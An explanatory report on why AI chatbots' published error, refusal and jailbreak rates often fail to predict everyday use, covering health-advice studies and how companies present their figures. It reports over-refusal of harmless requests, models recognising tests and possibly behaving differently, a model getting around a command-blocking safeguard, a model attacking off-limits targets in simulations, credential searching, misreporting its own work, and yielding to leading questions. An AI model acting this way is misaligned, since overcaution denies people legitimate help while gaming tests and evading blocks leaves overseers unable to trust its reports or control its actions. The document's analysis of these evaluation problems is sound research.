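Stronger safeguards usually block more harmless requests too. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, a trade-off Anthropic describes as a safety margin. Anthropic expects these classifiers to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

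OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as handling harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Its general tests show both improvements, but in biology Astra refuses more harmless requests than Sol does. In OpenAI's biology test, unsafe replies to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% for Sol to 0.2% for Astra, while mistaken refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a similar pattern when it tested both models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

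OpenAI also notes that some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a tendency to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the user. A refusal that protects the public from an anonymous attacker could also stop a hospital's security team from testing a repair. Security teams sometimes need to write a demonstration attack to prove that a software flaw is real. On OpenAI's test of this work, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access level for verified defenders.

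The balance between the two errors depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a million people ask an assistant about biology, and 100 of them want help that it should refuse. At SecureBio's rates, switching from Sol to Astra would block about 17 more of those 100 requests, but it would also mistakenly refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. The real increase in mistaken refusals is probably smaller, because everyday biology questions look less suspicious than a typical test question. Frustrating thousands of students and researchers might be justified if one of those 17 requests could contribute to a pandemic, but not if the answers are in any textbook.

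## Why test results often fail to carry over to everyday use

Someone choosing between two assistants will often look up which has the lower published error rate and assume that it will also make fewer errors for them. That assumption depends on five premises:

1. The test measures what the user means by reliability.
2. Its cases resemble the user's own.
3. The user works with the assistant in the way the testers did.
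4. The assistant behaves the same way in a test as outside it.
5. Nothing important has changed since the test.

A product may be better or worse in daily use than its test results suggest. Much of the evidence concerns health advice, which researchers have tested with exam questions, simulated patients and real people. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

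### What the test measures

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many of the benchmarks measured something that has no agreed definition, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Publication at a respected conference is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is valid, though the review doesn't prove that any particular benchmark ranks models wrongly.

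The answer format can change what a test measures. Multiple-choice options usually help a model. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, most of the models' accuracy came from exploiting the options. Options also raised scores in the audit based on BBC news, but they may have lowered scores in one prominent health test.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it that month on written patient cases. The feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases patients could have managed at home.

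Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame much of this on the test format. The prompts required the assistant to pick one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The researchers gave five other models the same asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 was right 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When these three could answer in their own words, they recommended emergency care every time. The other two, both Claude models, were always right in both formats.

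The difference was much smaller across 17 cases. The five models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% with messages like those a patient might type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place to third, but with so few cases the order could easily be due to chance.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They ran the original prompts on GPT-5.2 instead, and it chose emergency care for all 16 versions of the asthma case even though it had to answer with a letter. The format alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. The 51.6% is a valid result for ChatGPT Health under exam conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often the product underrates its users' emergencies.

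Scoring rules can also reward qualities other than reliability, such as length. On HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health answers, a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. OpenAI therefore takes points off answers of more than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra before this adjustment (58.4 to 56.9) but lower after it (56.5 to 58.3). Neither model's answers changed, so the ranking depends on how much the reader values longer answers.

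### The mix of easy and hard questions

A valid test can still pick the wrong assistant for a particular user. Suppose assistant A gets 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong, while assistant B gets 5% and 20% wrong. Each assistant's overall error rate depends on the mix:

overall rate = (share of easy questions × error rate on easy ones) + (share of hard questions × error rate on hard ones)

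| Share of hard questions | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% (everyday use) | 3.9% | 5.75% |
| 13% | 6.9% | 6.95% |
| 25% | 11.5% | 8.75% |
| 50% (the test) | 21% | 12.5% |

Chatbot B does far better on the test, but chatbot A makes about a third fewer errors in everyday use. Their error rates are equal when about 13% of the questions are hard. B might still suit someone whose few hard questions are the ones where errors have serious consequences.

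If B were better at both easy and hard questions, it would have the lower error rate with any mix of the two. The main argument for hard tests is that a model that knows more obscure facts may well know more common ones too. If the tester publishes separate results for easy and hard questions, readers can check whether the model that does better on the hard ones also does better on the easy ones. They can also put their own mix into the formula, provided that their easy and hard questions resemble those on the test.

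Those separate results are useful only if the test includes enough easy questions. With 500 easy questions, the 95% margin of error on the 3-point gap between A and B is about 2.3 points, so the tester can barely tell that A is better. With 100, the margin is about 5 points, which is larger than the gap. Tests built to be hard may have too few easy questions for this comparison.

Users can't easily find out which assistant makes fewer errors by trying both. At everyday error rates of 3.9% and 5.75%, they would have to ask each assistant about 1,000 questions before the margin of error shrank to the size of the 1.85-point gap between those rates.

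### When people use the assistant

Testers usually give an assistant a complete, clearly worded question and mark the reply, but users may leave out an important detail or misjudge the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study led from the University of Oxford, measured how much this matters.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants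 worked through up to two scenarios each, until every group had given 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right response about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

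The transcripts show two points at which correct information was lost:

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because users left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording mattered too. One participant described the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly advised going to hospital. Another, with the same symptoms, called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room.

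The second loss occurred because participants often didn't adopt a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant, so participants had to choose among mostly wrong ones. The conditions in participants' final answers were only slightly better, with 38.7% relevant.

Part of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours answers that list more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The scoring can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

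The models' scores on exam questions didn't predict how well people would do when using them. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

The models are now old, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, although the paper came out in February 2026. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI replied that its current models are significantly better at health questions, and cited internal data. A model that asks for missing details could well reduce the first loss. It is less clear that a more knowledgeable model would reduce the second, since participants already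 ignored many correct suggestions.

Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, told CNA that people might also behave differently when asking about their own health instead of a made-up case. Participants received £2.25, and their own health was not at stake. A frightened patient might describe symptoms either more carefully or less carefully than they did.

Replication with newer models would help separate these explanations. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026). A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a comparison of DeepSeek with a search engine on 48 health cases. Participants answer before and after using their tool, so the researchers can see whether using it leads them to correct wrong answers or abandon right ones.

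Consultations are harder for models than exams, even without an untrained user, because the model has to ask questions to find out what is wrong. In *MedRoundsQA*, hospital doctors in training and AI models interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors correctly diagnosed 48% of the cases and the models 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer turns.

### Leading questions

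Testers usually word factual questions neutrally, while users often include what they already believe. A research team led by the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in New York tested the effect of this with a method called HAUNT. It covers the 1,000 top-rated films on the website IMDb and the 1,000 most downloaded novels, and has three steps:

- The chatbot writes true and false statements about a film or novel.
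- It then judges whether those statements are true.
- The researchers press it to accept a false one, for example by asking about a scene that doesn't exist.

HAUNT compares a chatbot's answer under pressure with its own earlier answers, so the researchers didn't have to write an answer key for 2,000 works. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports the results of more than 40,000 questions to five chatbots. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time when pressed. ChatGPT and Grok resisted moderately well, and Claude resisted best. When the researchers asked about a nonexistent reference to Hitler in a film and then pressed the point in a follow-up message, agreement rose by 28%.

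A chatbot can do well on neutral questions and still agree with a user who is confidently wrong. Popular films are well documented, so ignorance is unlikely to explain all the errors. But RIT doesn't give the exact versions of the chatbots. It notes that the newest version of each was not always the least vulnerable, so users can't assume an upgrade will solve the problem.

The test of ChatGPT Health found a similar effect with more serious consequences. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the chatbot's recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). That would raise a 10% chance to 57%, and the ends of the interval would raise it to 29% and 80%, so the effect is clearly large but its size is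 very uncertain.

Leading questions had less influence in the election audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, where they rarely got models to endorse disputed claims. Chatbots may be better prepared for well-known political falsehoods than for an invented film scene or a relative's reassurance, so a low rate on one kind of leading question doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

### Simulated users

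Tests with real people are slow and expensive, so many testers have an AI model play the user. HalluHard generates its follow-up questions this way and found that most error rates rose in later turns. OpenAI also uses simulated users in some of its mental health tests. These tests cover longer conversations than single-question tests do, but they predict everyday results only if the simulated users behave like people.

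Bean and colleagues checked this by repeating their study with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. Their accuracy at naming conditions in a given scenario had no detectable relationship with people's accuracy.

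*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. The tasks were planning trips, meals and gifts, and learning a skill. People tended to work step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups also differed in the feedback they gave and in how much they noticed hallucinations.

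Some of these differences may come from the assistants, because the simulated users talked only to GPT models, while the human users also talked to Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. But if simulated users ask for everything at once, a test that relies on them will include too few gradual conversations in which an early error can affect everything that follows.

Wang and colleagues did find similarities between simulated and real users, such as in how useful their conversations were. Simulation can therefore be good enough to find faults or compare versions of a model. Estimating how often people will run into a fault requires evidence that the simulated users match real ones in the ways that affect how often it occurs.

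### Leaked questions and training for the test

A model's measured error rate can be too low if test questions have leaked into its training data. Suppose a model's true error rate on a subject is 20%, but 30% of the test questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right. Its measured error rate would be 14%, but a user asking new questions would still get wrong answers 20% of the time.

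One way to detect whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data is to write a new test of the same difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this with about 1,200 new problems that matched a popular public set. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems. Scores tended to fall further for models that were better at reproducing the old questions, which suggests that memorisation was partly responsible. The leading models' scores fell only a little, so leakage doesn't make every public score worthless.

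Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a test without copying its questions. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models, including four versions of one hate speech detector. The detector's developers had trained each new version on further examples that people had written to fool it. This extra training did not improve its scores on real Reddit posts. The first version scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the later ones scored 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59.

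Hate speech detection is a narrower task than refusing harmful requests, but training against jailbreaks carries the same risk that improvements won't extend to unfamiliar cases. OpenAI therefore included a held-out attacker in Astra's fixed jailbreak test. Training for a test is legitimate if the improvement does extend to unfamiliar cases.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently than in everyday use. Researchers look for signs of this awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

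When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. In Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage, Astra's rate was 41.1% with very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves in general.

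The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more its measured failure rate can understate the true one. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and fails 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 9.6% of test cases, the measured rate is 1.8%, close to the true 2%. If it recognises 50.6%, the measured rate is about 1%, half the true rate. The distortion could be larger still if the model sometimes recognises a test without writing that down.

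In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall. Astra's improvement doesn't seem to be explained by the models recognising that they were being tested, because the reduction was about 57% when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed such awareness.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its simulated environment was real, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation, but still attacked off-limits targets. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes its environment is simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their task.

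All of these results come from tests of whether a model breaks rules or deceives people, so they don't show how much awareness of being tested changes hallucination or jailbreak rates. The effect on hallucination rates is probably limited, because recognising a quiz doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, though it could make the model guess more or abstain more. Jailbreak rates seem more vulnerable, because they depend on whether a model gives forbidden help that it is usually capable of giving. A model that recognises a jailbreak test might refuse more often than it would with a real attacker, or it might comply because it treats the test as harmless.

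### Changes after the test

Even an accurate result describes a past version of the system. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from the figures published at launch. It also changes its test questions and graders, and advises against comparing scores from different system cards. Web search also makes answers vary, as Full Fact's daily audit found when the same question got different answers on different days.

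Users' questions can change even if the product doesn't. Hate speech is an extreme case, because people keep inventing insults and giving old words new meanings. "Gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult in Britain, for example. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The newest model, GPT-4o, scored highest overall, but its score for recognising hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on those from 2022.

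A second experiment replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that kept the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences.

The researchers then compared how the models ranked on each of these two experiments with how they ranked on four established tests with fixed content. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and every 90% interval included zero. With only 20 models, the intervals are wide, so some weak relationships may exist. But a high score on the fixed tests was not a good reason to expect a model to cope better with changing language.

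The answers to most factual questions change more slowly than slang does. A test of historical dates could stay useful for years, but one on office-holders or benefit rates can go out of date within months.

### Results that do carry over

Some tests do predict results elsewhere. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional, its test of answers for clinicians, have predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on older versions of HealthBench have. Astra scored 64.7 on it, up from 60.5 for Sol, while both scored 95.5 on an older version that barely separates recent models. OpenAI gives no figures for the other tests, so outsiders can't check how strong the relationship is. Those other results are also test scores, which the Oxford study shows can differ widely from what people achieve with a chatbot.

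Chatbots can keep the same ranking even when a different test gives them different rates. This happened in the BBC news audit when the chatbots had to answer without options to choose from. The questions still covered the same subject and came from the same source, which probably helped keep the ranking the same.

However, tests can agree because they miss the same things, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The four fixed hate speech tests correlated somewhat with each other (0.36 on average), but none of them predicted the rankings on changing language.

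Comparing test results with real conversations provides more convincing evidence. OpenAI did this for sycophancy, measuring the same behaviour with similar messages in both settings, and found a similar drop on the test and in real use. A single success doesn't show that the next model's test results will carry over as well, but a developer with access to real conversations can repeat the comparison at every release.

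## How to assess figures reported by the companies themselves

Developers can measure things about a chatbot that nobody else can, because they have the users' conversations, every version of the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks. Outside testers get much less access. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them. It couldn't read Sol's reasoning at all, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it measured how often Astra recognised a test.

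Developers are also often more candid in their system cards than the headlines suggest. In Astra's card, OpenAI admits that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and warns that it expects error rates to be far higher in user-flagged conversations than in ordinary use. Six days after the launch, the company expanded its warnings about what its alignment tests can't establish.

News coverage often omits such limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, without explaining what the test measured. It did warn that all the figures came from OpenAI and that nobody had independently reproduced them at release.

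### What the developer gets to choose

The developer has a product to sell, and it chooses the test, the settings, the comparison and when to publish. These choices can make its model look better than it is, even if every published number is accurate.

A company can report very different rates from the same test. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a second model that blocks commands it judges unsafe, and OpenAI tested whether its models would try to get around a block. In the system card, OpenAI reports that the older model, Sol, tried to in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited a gap in the blocking system. OpenAI's launch post lists only 0.29% for Sol, which is apparently the narrower count. Someone who read only the post would have underestimated how often Sol tried to get around a block by a factor of about 17. The newer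 model, Astra, had a rate of zero on both counts, so the choice happened to make the older model look better.

The reasoning effort setting matters too, because the launch post reports the model's best score at any effort setting. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% at all five settings, and each measurement has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the five results will average about 3.8%. Much of this bias cancels out if the developer treats both models in a comparison the same way, but the published rate will still be too low for someone who uses the default setting.

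Readers also need to check which model produced the scores under each label. OpenAI explains in the footnotes to its launch post that "GPT-5.6 Sol" is the version in the developer interface, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different version. Some scores labelled Claude Fable come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. On a health test that OpenAI ran, Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1's provider refused. These practices are reasonable, but readers who skip the footnotes will misread the scores.

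Most people read about a model on the day it comes out. If a company corrects a figure three weeks later, few of those readers will see the correction.

### The GPT-6 Astra launch

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for Astra shortly after 2 pm US Eastern time, withdrew it, and put it back online later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini reconstructed the changes from copies in an internet archive:

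| Time of copy | Astra's hallucination rate | Sol's hallucination rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 pm to 3:11 pm | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |
| 3 September, 5:20 pm | 2% | 9.4% | 79% |
| 4 September, when Forlini published | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |

The relative reduction is the gap between the two rates divided by the older model's rate. The original figures give (12.2 − 4.2)/12.2, or 66%, and the revised figures give (9.4 − 2)/9.4, or 79%. The revision made Astra's advantage look larger in relative terms, even though the gap shrank from 8 percentage points to 7.4. Copies of the post from 5 and 10 September still have the original figures.

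OpenAI first told Forlini that it had withdrawn the post because of a software bug, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. To explain the figures, a spokesperson cited the usual variation between test runs and said that OpenAI had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. That general explanation leaves open what changed in the hallucination test and why OpenAI then changed it back.

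Chance could explain the change only if the test is small. With 500 independent cases in each run, chance could plausibly produce a difference of up to about 2.1 points between two runs, close to the 2.2-point fall in Astra's rate. With 5,000 cases, the limit would be about 0.7 points. Rerunning the same questions should produce even less variation. OpenAI hasn't given the number of cases, so readers can't check whether chance is a plausible explanation. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which suggests but doesn't prove that a change affected both, such as a different grading method or the removal of faulty questions.

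Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score. The restored figures are some evidence against this explanation for the hallucination rate, because a company that only wanted the best-looking number would have kept the 2%.

The definition of the test matters more than the revision. OpenAI lists the 4.2% as an "internal hallucination benchmark" in its table of alignment results. Elsewhere in the post, it describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is 2.9, so this is probably the same test, although OpenAI doesn't say so. If so, a model would fail by claiming, for example, that it can open a file when it can't, but not by getting the date of a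 battle wrong. The 4.2% would then be almost no guide to how often Astra gets facts wrong.

Other scores in the post changed as well:

- On a test of exploiting recently discovered software flaws, Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5% and then went back to 5.5%. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times the lower figure but only 3.4 times the higher one.
- On a set of very hard maths problems, Claude Fable 5.1's score went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and was back at 87.8% by 5 September.
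- On a health test, the scores of two Anthropic models rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points, which made Astra's lead smaller.

OpenAI has given two explanations for Sol's differing scores on the software test, and they are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. But in a footnote to the later copy of the post, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of a step limit that customers using maximum effort wouldn't face. The sevenfold improvement is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of what Sol can do in practice. The test also has only 20 flaws, which is another reason for caution.

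Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version and test set-up are still changing. He would like companies to report what they changed about a test whenever they revise a score. Until they do, anyone who quotes a launch figure should record when they read it and keep a copy.

### Revisions and retired tests

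The system card is easier to follow than the launch post because it has a dated change log. On 22 September, OpenAI announced there that a misconfiguration had affected Astra's HealthBench scores. Astra's score on the version for clinicians was 63.4 in the launch post and is 64.7 in the corrected card. Sol's score is 60.5, so Astra's lead grew from 2.9 points to 4.2. OpenAI was right to correct the error and announce it, but it didn't explain the misconfiguration or print the old values beside the new ones. A reader who compares the card with an article from early September could therefore mistake the correction for an improvement in the model.

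Even honest corrections can bias a company's results if staff look for mistakes only when a score disappoints them. Suppose set-up errors lower the scores on two tests and raise them on two others. Staff who investigate only the low scores will correct those and publish the inflated ones unchanged. There is no evidence that this happened with HealthBench, but the possibility is a reason to ask whether a company checks its good results as carefully as its bad ones.

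Retiring a saturated test is usually sound, and OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests for this reason. But outsiders can no longer see whether a later model gets worse on them. A series of cards can also seem to show steady progress from low scores if the developer keeps replacing tests its models pass with tests they fail. OpenAI handled HealthBench better. It considers the original version close to its limit but still reports the results alongside those of the newer one.

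When a developer adopts a new test, it normally reruns the previous model on it, which makes the comparison within that card fairer but means that the same model has different scores in different cards. Suppose model A has an error rate of 10% and model B 8% in one card, and in the next card, which uses a harder test, B has 12% and C 9%. Comparing A's 10% with C's 9% suggests a reduction of only 10%. Multiplying the ratios within each card gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, a reduction of 40%. This is the better method, but it works only if A and B would have kept the same ratio on the harder test. Astra's card even contains two sets of results for Astra on some alignment tests, because OpenAI updated those tests after the launch and put the new results in an appendix.

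OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length, which is sound because the company publishes the formula and the unadjusted scores. On the version for clinicians, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, so its score drops by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5's answers are longer, and its score drops from 57.2 to 51.8. Astra therefore leads GPT-5.5 by 11 points before the adjustment and 12.9 after it. Comparing the two models on either set of scores is legitimate, but comparing an adjusted score with an unadjusted one from another source is a mistake.

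Publishing results as a chart without stating the values is harder to defend. OpenAI charts Astra's results on user-flagged conversations but gives no rates in the text, only the claim that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors. Reading values off a chart adds error. If two bars stand at 20% and 14%, the true relative reduction is 30%, but a reader who misjudges each bar by one point could calculate anything from 21% to 38%. Comparing the chart with one in the next card would add a second set of reading errors. A company needs the values to draw the chart, so it could easily print them too.

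### "Half as many errors"

A relative claim leaves out the starting rate. Halving an error rate of 20% prevents 100 errors in every 1,000 replies, while halving a rate of 0.2% prevents one. Sellers can also describe a small change in whichever way sounds more impressive. If an assistant's share of correct answers rises from 98% to 99%, its accuracy has improved by about 1% and its errors have fallen by 50%.

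OpenAI states in its safety overview for Astra that the model received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks. The overview omits the rates, but the OpenAI system card gives them. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, or 0.063% and 0.135% of tasks, so Astra had about one fewer flag in every 1,400 tasks. With so few flags, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between about 30% and 69%, if the flags are independent. Flags for minor misbehaviour were much more common and fell by only 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. The overview also omits that flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent.

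When a company reports only the ratio between two models' rates, readers can't tell how often either model fails. OpenAI tested how often its models misreport their own work on coding tasks and how often they fail to mention that their search tool is broken. The text gives the results at maximum effort only as ratios, with Sol's rate about 4 times Astra's on coding and 10 times on the broken search tool. A tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5%, which would affect users every day, or 0.5% against 0.05%, which few would notice. OpenAI also selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage it, so even the full rates would not show how often these failures happen in ChatGPT.

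Independent testers also summarize results as relative reductions. Artificial Analysis announced that Astra "hallucinates half as much" as Sol, but it also published the rates, 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol, so readers could see that the reduction was 45% and Astra's rate was still high.

### When outsiders check the figures

Readers can rarely use the developers' own figures to compare companies. OpenAI's launch post leaves the hallucination test row blank for every Claude and Gemini model. Google's FACTS tests measure accuracy instead, so a higher score is better. On jailbreaks, OpenAI reports the share of attacks that its model refuses on its own, while Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 rates cyber jailbreaks by severity and describes how long outside experts spent looking for them, and neither kind of result can be converted into the other. Someone choosing between the three companies will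 learn more from outsiders who test all of them in the same way, as Artificial Analysis does for hallucinations and FAR.AI does for the cost of a jailbreak.

Outsiders can also check whether a developer's own claims hold up. Two coding tests appear both in OpenAI's launch post and in the results that Artificial Analysis published six days later:

| Test | Astra and Sol, according to OpenAI | Astra and Sol, according to Artificial Analysis |
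|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% and 37.3% | 59% and 40% |
| DeepSWE | 74.1% and 72.7% | 68% and 72% |

On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis confirmed Astra's approximate score and the size of its lead. When it ran the same test inside OpenAI's coding tool for a different ranking, it got 56% and 37%, which shows how much the set-up matters. On DeepSWE, it found that Sol did better. The two testers may have used different versions or settings, but a lead of 1.4 points is clearly too small to rely on when the tester changes.

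The hallucination rates can't confirm each other in this way, because Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge and OpenAI probably tested claims about the model's abilities. Both found a large improvement from Sol to Astra, which makes it more plausible that Astra is more honest in general but doesn't verify the 4.2%.

A tester can also confirm a company's reported score and publish a lower one beside it. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the test, got the same result with software adapted to OpenAI's model, but 62.7% with its standard software. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to the launch post that it had used its own software and changed two settings. The standard score is better for comparing companies, but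 the higher score may show what customers using OpenAI's software would get if their tasks resemble the puzzles.

Outside tests can show that a company's claim applies more narrowly than it seems, without contradicting it. OpenAI's launch post opens with a test in which Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a different simulation, where internet access seemed to be available by accident, and found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI published these results in its own system card.

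Competitors can be useful testers because they have the expertise and no reason to be generous. In an earlier exercise, OpenAI ran its own hallucination and jailbreak tests on Anthropic's Claude models. On the hallucination tests, the models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. On the jailbreak tests, they did worse overall than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, though, Claude was level with o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader, and without that check OpenAI would have published a false lead for its own model.

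Outside audits, whether required by law or promised voluntarily, will make published error rates more trustworthy only if the auditor has to check the rates. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without rerunning a hallucination test. To verify a rate, the auditor would need the test cases, the model's replies, the grader's instructions, the exact version tested, and any earlier runs the company decided not to publish, which are the hardest of these for outsiders to reconstruct.

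### Questions to ask, in order

The order of the questions matters because even a precise, well-verified figure is useless to someone who needs to know about a different kind of failure. The table applies the questions to two claims about Astra. The first, reported by The Next Web, is that its hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The second is that it refused 91.5% of OpenAI's fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59.0% for Sol.

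| Question | Hallucination claim | Jailbreak claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What counted as a failure? | Probably a false claim about the model's own abilities | Giving unsafe help |
| 2. Who chose the cases, and how? | OpenAI, by a method it hasn't described | Attacker models wrote them to beat earlier GPT models |
| 3. What is the rate a share of? | Unclear | Attacks in the set, so it isn't the chance that a persistent attacker fails |
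| 4. Which version, settings and safeguards? | Each model's best result at any effort, in a research set-up or the developer interface | The main model, without the filters that protect the product |
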